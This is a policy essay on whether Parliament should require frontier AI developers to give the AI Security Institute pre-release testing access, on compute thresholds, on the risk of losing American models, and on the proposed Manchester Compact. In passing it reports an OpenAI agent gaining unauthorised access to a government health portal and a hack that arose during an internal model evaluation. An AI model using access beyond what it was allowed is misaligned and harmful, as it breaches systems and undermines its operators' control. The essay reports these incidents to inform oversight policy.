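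Controls on internal use should depend on what the model can do and which systems it can access. An unreleased model that writes marketing copy doesn't need much containment, but one that can find software flaws and connect to the internet does. The Hugging Face hack happened during an internal evaluation, so a law that applies only from release would not have covered it. Officials could at least use compute notices to identify which companies to ask about their precautions.

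Incident reporting needs the simplest criterion, because the event itself triggers the duty, but Parliament still has to decide who must report. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan in September what reporting requirements applied to the Hugging Face case, in a letter published as House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The Cyber Bill covers essential services, which could not tell ministers what happened inside a laboratory in California. Requiring reports from large developers, defined by their total compute or revenue, would fill much of that gap.

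Independent verification could involve people outside government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for British testing firms, particularly those working on critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service could then certify the firms that met them. This would ease AISI's workload, but if developers chose and paid their own testers, the testers would have a reason to be lenient. AISI would need to repeat a sample of the tests.

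According to Rough, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 already lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had made none by mid-October. Westminster Brief reports that a minister told MPs the Act could bring unregulated chatbots within its rules. These powers seem a poor basis for making a company hand over an unreleased model so that AISI can test the model's ability to hack.

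### Powers and trust

The main argument against giving AISI powers is that companies may tell it less. A developer that wants help finding flaws might give AISI an early version, remove the safeguards so that testers can see the model's full capabilities, and lend them an engineer. A developer that is legally required to cooperate will probably involve its lawyers and provide only what the law requires. The many vulnerabilities that companies fixed before release are good evidence that cooperation works, and AISI could lose some of that cooperation.

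AISI could also lose staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it has attracted leading technical people even though it pays less than private companies. People who took a pay cut to do research may not want to prepare enforcement cases.

But the events of September 2026 weaken the argument from trust. AISI had no power to punish anyone, and the companies had no obvious quarrel with it. It lost access because another government asked for this, despite its good relations with the laboratories. The refusals reported in 2024 also came when cooperation with the institute was purely voluntary. Trust seems to improve the quality of access once a company has agreed to give it, but can't guarantee that the company will agree.

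A legal duty could leave much of the cooperation in place. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, oliritchie proposed enforcing what companies have already agreed to do, including testing before release and telling the government how they tested. Companies that already keep their promises would have little new to fear, and would benefit if rivals had to do the same. They might still share more than the minimum, because finding a flaw before release is cheaper than dealing with it afterwards.

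Metreweli compared independent evaluation with safety assessment in aviation and medicine. Aviation also offers a way to protect trust. In Britain, one body investigates air accidents without assigning blame, and another regulates airlines. Pilots can be more open with investigators who cannot take away their licences.

AISI could test models and publish its findings or pass them on, while a separate regulator enforced the duty to provide access and decided whether to delay a release. The two roles would not be fully separate, because companies would know that a bad test result could lead the regulator to order a delay. Parliament could reduce this problem by letting AISI pass on only evidence of serious danger and share ordinary flaws only with the developer.

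There is less agreement about who the regulator should be. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a single AI regulator with enforcement powers, according to its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). In a Lords debate in June (Parallel Parliament, 2026), one speaker preferred a short law requiring existing regulators to apply common principles, and warned against spending seven years on legislation, as happened with the Online Safety Act. This approach would be quicker for AI used in banks or hospitals, but no existing regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model before anyone has bought it.

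Whoever gets the powers will also have to answer to Parliament more promptly than AISI has. In July the Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI, and the request went unconfirmed for almost two months, according to the committee's letter to AISI's director (2026). The abolition of AISI's department in July may have contributed to the delay, but a similar delay would be much harder to excuse in a body that could stop a company from selling its product.

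On balance, Parliament should require developers to give AISI access and should leave enforcement to another body. Compute would normally trigger notification and most testing, and stopping a model would require evidence of danger. AISI would keep the role in which companies have been most willing to help it, but they could no longer withdraw at will.

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing on 6 December, the day after Metreweli's speech. He argued that British rules could make the country lose access to models developed abroad, and did not base his case on trust in AISI.

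## Whether separate British rules would cost access to American models

Reynolds gave the BBC two arguments against a frontier AI law. The first was that the most advanced models appear in the United States and then, after a delay, in China, so no other country can slow them down by passing a law. The second was that a law might leave Britain without access to those models, which he called "counterproductive". *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he repeated the access argument when the conversation turned to compulsory testing.

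The first argument is true but is a weak objection to testing. Parliament can't control what a company trains in Texas, but it can set conditions for selling the model in Britain, just as British safety rules apply to cars built in Germany. Reynolds also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026), but hardly anyone who wants a law expects that.

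### The case against acting alone

The access argument is much stronger, because Britain gets most of its advanced AI from abroad. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Business Quarter notes that British organisations increasingly get AI through software subscriptions and cloud services, so a rule aimed at a few developers could affect products in many industries.

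A high compute threshold spares British start-ups from legal duties, but it could still harm them as customers. Most of the companies it covers are American, and the start-ups build on those companies' models. They would lose access to any model the rule kept out of Britain.

Smith also argues that getting the best models late would weaken a country's cyber defence. In October someone using OpenAI's tools found a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. If British defenders had to wait for AISI to finish testing a model, they would be late to find and fix such flaws in their own systems, while attackers abroad could already be using the model to look for them.

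Even short delays could leave British users a version behind much of the time. If a developer released a better model every 60 days and British testing held up each one by 30 days, they would be behind half the time. The delay would disappear if AISI received each model 30 days before its planned launch, and AISI already tests some models before release. But developers often finish a model shortly before they launch it, and testing an earlier version may miss problems in the final one.

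American officials could also forbid what British law required, as the White House's request in September showed. If British law had made AISI's tests a condition of sale at the time, British customers would have had to wait until the two governments settled the matter. Parliament could let a regulator waive the test when a foreign government blocks it, although that would give the American government a way to suspend part of a British law.

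Late access is therefore a realistic worry, but a developer with many British customers is less likely to withdraw permanently. Suppose it earns $300 million a year in profit from Britain, and the testing law costs it $20 million a year in staff and paperwork. Losing all its British profit for 30 days after each of four launches in a year would cost it about $99 million more, but it would still be about $181 million better off staying. A developer with only $9 million of British profit might well leave, but a revenue test would probably exempt many companies of that size.

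In the remarks Faisal quotes, Reynolds names no developer that has threatened to leave. He wants Britain to depend less on foreign models by building a "sovereign capability" with British firms. That is probably years away, judging by Narayan's argument this autumn that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence.

### American influence since 2025

British ministers had reasons to worry about the American government's reaction well before Reynolds spoke. On 11 February 2025, at an AI summit in Paris, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. JD Vance, the American vice-president, had told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a new industry.

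The British government said it refused to sign the declaration because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Starmer's spokesman said he was not aware of the American reasons. The official explanation is plausible, because three days later ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and focused it more on crime and national security. The new name also suited an American administration that disliked talk of AI safety.

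An anonymous Labour MP told reporters that Britain had little choice but to follow the United States. The MP feared that American companies might stop working with the institute if Britain seemed too restrictive. Reynolds said something similar on the record 22 months later.

In February 2025, unnamed Labour sources told City AM about the delay to the bill and linked it to the government's wish to stay close to the Trump administration. Ministers did not give this reason in public. Neither account shows that Washington asked Britain to drop the bill, and ministers may have guessed what it would prefer.

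In September 2025, during Trump's state visit, Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum with no legal force. They promised to cooperate on "pro-innovation" AI policy and to form a partnership between AISI and its American counterpart. American companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside the deal. A safety law would have given the Americans something to complain about, though it would not have broken the deal.

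Newspapers reported that by December Washington had suspended work on its technology deal with Britain because of disputes over other matters, including Britain's digital services tax and food standards. Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so avoiding one had not protected the agreement. But the episode shows that American officials will use technology agreements as leverage, and a testing law would give them another reason to do so.

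### Eight years of delayed releases

The best evidence on access is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The paper covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares each model's release in the United States with its release in the EU and Britain, and uses public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay.

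The researchers found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. That is roughly 26 and 41 releases, so the study's total of 68 cases seems to count the two markets separately. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. If the same share applied to Britain alone, regulation would explain about 21 delayed or withheld releases in eight years. The true number is probably lower, because the researchers found higher regulatory barriers in the EU.

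Meta delayed or withheld about 15% of its releases in Britain, twice the overall rate. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's capability index. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which ranked first at the time, although European software developers could use the model through Anthropic's programming interface from the start.

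Smith cites the 7% figure as evidence that regulation "is already delaying" British access, but that was out of date by October. Delays became rarer over the period, and the researchers found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld in Britain or the EU in the first five months of 2026.

The main legal cause of the delays was data protection, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video seemed to be affected more than text models. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any releases.

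This doesn't show that a frontier safety law would be harmless. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the data ended. Britain had no frontier safety law. Data protection law also differs from compulsory testing, because a company worried about privacy may leave out a feature or train on different data, but it can't avoid waiting for a compulsory test by changing the product.

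The researchers' judgements about causes are also less certain than the release dates. A company that isn't ready to launch has some reason to blame European regulators, and outsiders can rarely see its internal discussions. The headline figures are harder to interpret because they combine delays with refusals, and a week's delay is a much smaller loss than a permanent absence.

The study found more delays in the EU than in Britain, although their data protection laws are broadly similar. The researchers think this is probably because European regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If so, developers will tolerate a rule better when they know early what it requires. A published compute threshold is better in this respect than Lord Clement-Jones's definition, which would have let a minister use any criterion that seemed relevant.

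The researchers also found a more immediate threat to access. Because of American export controls, Anthropic withdrew Fable, which had been widely available, and a version of Mythos offered to selected organisations. The researchers concluded that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier for Europe than regulation. The White House's request in September, made after their study, supports the same conclusion.

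Britain can therefore lose access without passing any law. That weakens Reynolds's case for waiting but doesn't refute it, because a British law could add a second cause of delay to the American one. Ministers would learn much more from a repeat of the study covering releases since August 2026, because the Commission can now enforce the AI Act.

### British law with effects abroad

While Kyle was still planning his bill, *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) argued almost the reverse of Reynolds's position. The paper, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reports the conclusions of a meeting of experts. The experts thought that because the leading developers are abroad, Britain should design its law to influence them, and that it should act quickly while few other countries had rules.

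One possible approach is a "London Effect", named after the Brussels effect, in which companies apply the EU's strict rules everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more than following the stricter rules. Companies accept the EU's rules because its market is too large to abandon. Britain's economy is about a fifth the size of the EU's, so a company has less to lose by leaving.

Safety testing may still suit a smaller country. A developer sells much the same model everywhere, so when AISI finds a dangerous flaw, the developer will normally fix it for all its customers. Companies have already done this with flaws that AISI found under voluntary agreements. British testing can improve products abroad without any foreign government adopting British law, provided the developer agrees to the test.

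Caputo and colleagues also wanted Britain to rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it could. If American officials had already tested whether a model could help with biological weapons, AISI could accept their results and test only for risks they had not covered. This would shorten delays and might have made September's dispute easier to settle. But the Americans would have to share their results, and Britain might want to be stricter about risks to its own infrastructure.

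For emergencies, they suggested a clause that would extend the law to any company whose systems might do Britain serious "foreseeable" harm. A developer could not escape it just by refusing to sell in Britain, so it would have less to gain from leaving. But it is hard to judge whether harm is foreseeable before anyone has tested the model, and a company with no British assets would be hard to fine. The clause makes sense as a backstop, as they intended, but it would be a poor rule for deciding which models AISI should test every month.

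The paper also suggests that AISI could offer free evaluations and a safety certificate to developers of open-weight models, who may earn little from Britain and have no reason to cooperate. A small developer might value both, but AISI has already said that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe.

Britain can no longer lead on frontier AI regulation by acting first. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, reports that on 10 November Australia announced compulsory duties for frontier AI companies, after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government health statistics portal. The word "Mandated" in the headline is premature, because the Australian government expects to legislate in early 2027. The planned law would create a regulator and require rapid incident reports and independent evaluations of models.

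Australia has well under half of Britain's population. If American companies keep releasing their best models there after the law takes effect, Reynolds's warning will look much weaker. He will have been right if they leave. British ministers could wait to see what happens, but they probably wouldn't know until 2028.

### Borrowing California's definition

Britain could lower the risk of delays by using definitions that American companies already follow. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. If Parliament copied these thresholds, the companies covered would already have lawyers, records and safety documents in place to comply with the state laws.

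How much this would help depends on the duty. The table compares some possible British duties with those California already imposes on large frontier developers.

| Possible British duty | Already required in California? | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Report serious incidents | Yes, normally within 15 days | A second report, perhaps with a shorter deadline |
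| Declare that a model has passed 10^26 FLOP | Not directly, but the developer has to know | A one-line statement |
| Let AISI test a model before release | No | Engineers' time and a possible delay |
| Delay a release when a regulator orders it | No | Less control over the launch date |

A company is very unlikely to leave Britain over the first three duties. Reynolds objects to compulsory testing, which California does not require, so copying California's definitions would not remove his objection. Copying them would at least end arguments about which companies the law covers. Ministers could also introduce the cheaper duties first.

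If Britain copied California's criteria, its law would have the same gaps. The threshold of 10^26 FLOP is probably too high to cover many capable Chinese models, and the revenue test would exempt a small company with a dangerous model. The law would mostly cover American companies, which might annoy the US government more than a law that also covered their Chinese rivals.

The American rules may not last. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the federal government has opposed the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If a court or Congress removed California's duties, companies would have to produce the same documents for Britain alone, and copying the definition would save them much less.

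A federal bill that Anthropic has been circulating in Congress would override some state laws. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

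This is one company's draft, and the advocates preferred the main bill already before Congress. But any federal law would change what Britain could gain or lose from separate rules. If the law required independent testing, AISI would have less to add, because companies would already have evaluators and a timetable. If it only set strict conditions for blocking a model, British testing would be more unusual and American companies would have more reason to resist it.

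Parliament should therefore not define a frontier developer simply as a company that California's law covers, because American legislators or judges could then change the scope of a British law, perhaps by accident. Parliament could instead put 10^26 FLOP and the revenue figure in its own Act and let ministers amend them with the approval of both Houses. A revenue threshold in pounds would diverge from the American one as the exchange rate moved, so it might be worth stating the threshold in dollars, though that would look odd in an Act of Parliament.

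### The Manchester Compact

Ministers' alternative is to seek an international agreement first. Burnham announced in September that he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to broker a global deal. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes his pitch as Britain acting as an "honest broker". By 2 December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) had reported that the agreement would come before any dedicated British legislation.

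The Prime Minister's Office calls the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact and lists four "guardrails". Under the first three, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, and independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. The fourth is a broad promise that AI will serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

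The first three resemble what MPs want from a British law. The third is close to the independent testing that Reynolds rejected six days later, although Burnham would rather have many countries adopt it together. The two positions are consistent, because if all the large markets require the same checks, a developer can't avoid them by leaving one country, and no country loses models to another.

The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China. The AI Security Institute already belongs to a network of ten official bodies that share methods for testing AI, and its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first joint guidance. That network includes the United States but not China, where developers build many of the leading open-weight models.

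G20 agreements have no legal force, however, and each needs the consent of every member. China and the United States would both have to accept the wording on independent checks, which gives them a reason to make it vague. Governments have already agreed in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) that no state or company can manage all the risks alone, but it is much harder to agree on who must do what. The declaration, published on 10 November, is unrelated to the one Britain refused to sign in 2025.

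No published British text specifies which models the compact would cover. The announcement from the Prime Minister's Office refers to "frontier AI models" and to AI systems generally, but gives no compute threshold, capability test or list of companies. Narayan did not define frontier models either when he told an audience at Imperial College in October that openly distributed models make it impossible to be "an isolated island".

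The AI Security Institute (AISI) is preparing the technical standards and plans to publish details before the G20 meeting in Miami this month. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes the aim as secure development of "the most capable AI systems". This phrase has the same problem as the Bletchley definition, because the systems it covers change whenever someone releases a better model. AISI also writes that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements". A vague scope does little harm in voluntary guidance, but governments will need to define it if they later turn the standards into law.

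King Charles had also unveiled voluntary AI principles agreed with Google, Nvidia and OpenAI a few days before Reynolds's interview. Such principles can't cause Britain to lose access to models, because a company that dislikes them can ignore them. They also can't restore the access AISI lost in September.

Waiting for the compact would delay legislation until around the end of 2028, assuming the G20 agreed on it in late 2027, ministers introduced a bill straight away, and the bill moved as slowly as the Cyber Bill. If the largest training runs kept doubling every six months, they would by then be about 16 times their present size. A general election is due by August 2029.

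Burnham has kept the option of acting at home before the negotiations end, according to Business Quarter, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants him to use it. The committee supports an international convention but considers it one of five approaches that may all be necessary, and has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure one in 2027. A British law might make it harder for Burnham to act as a broker if Washington saw it as an attack on American companies. A modest law that asked developers to declare large training runs and report serious incidents would carry little of that risk and let Britain bring a working example to the negotiations.
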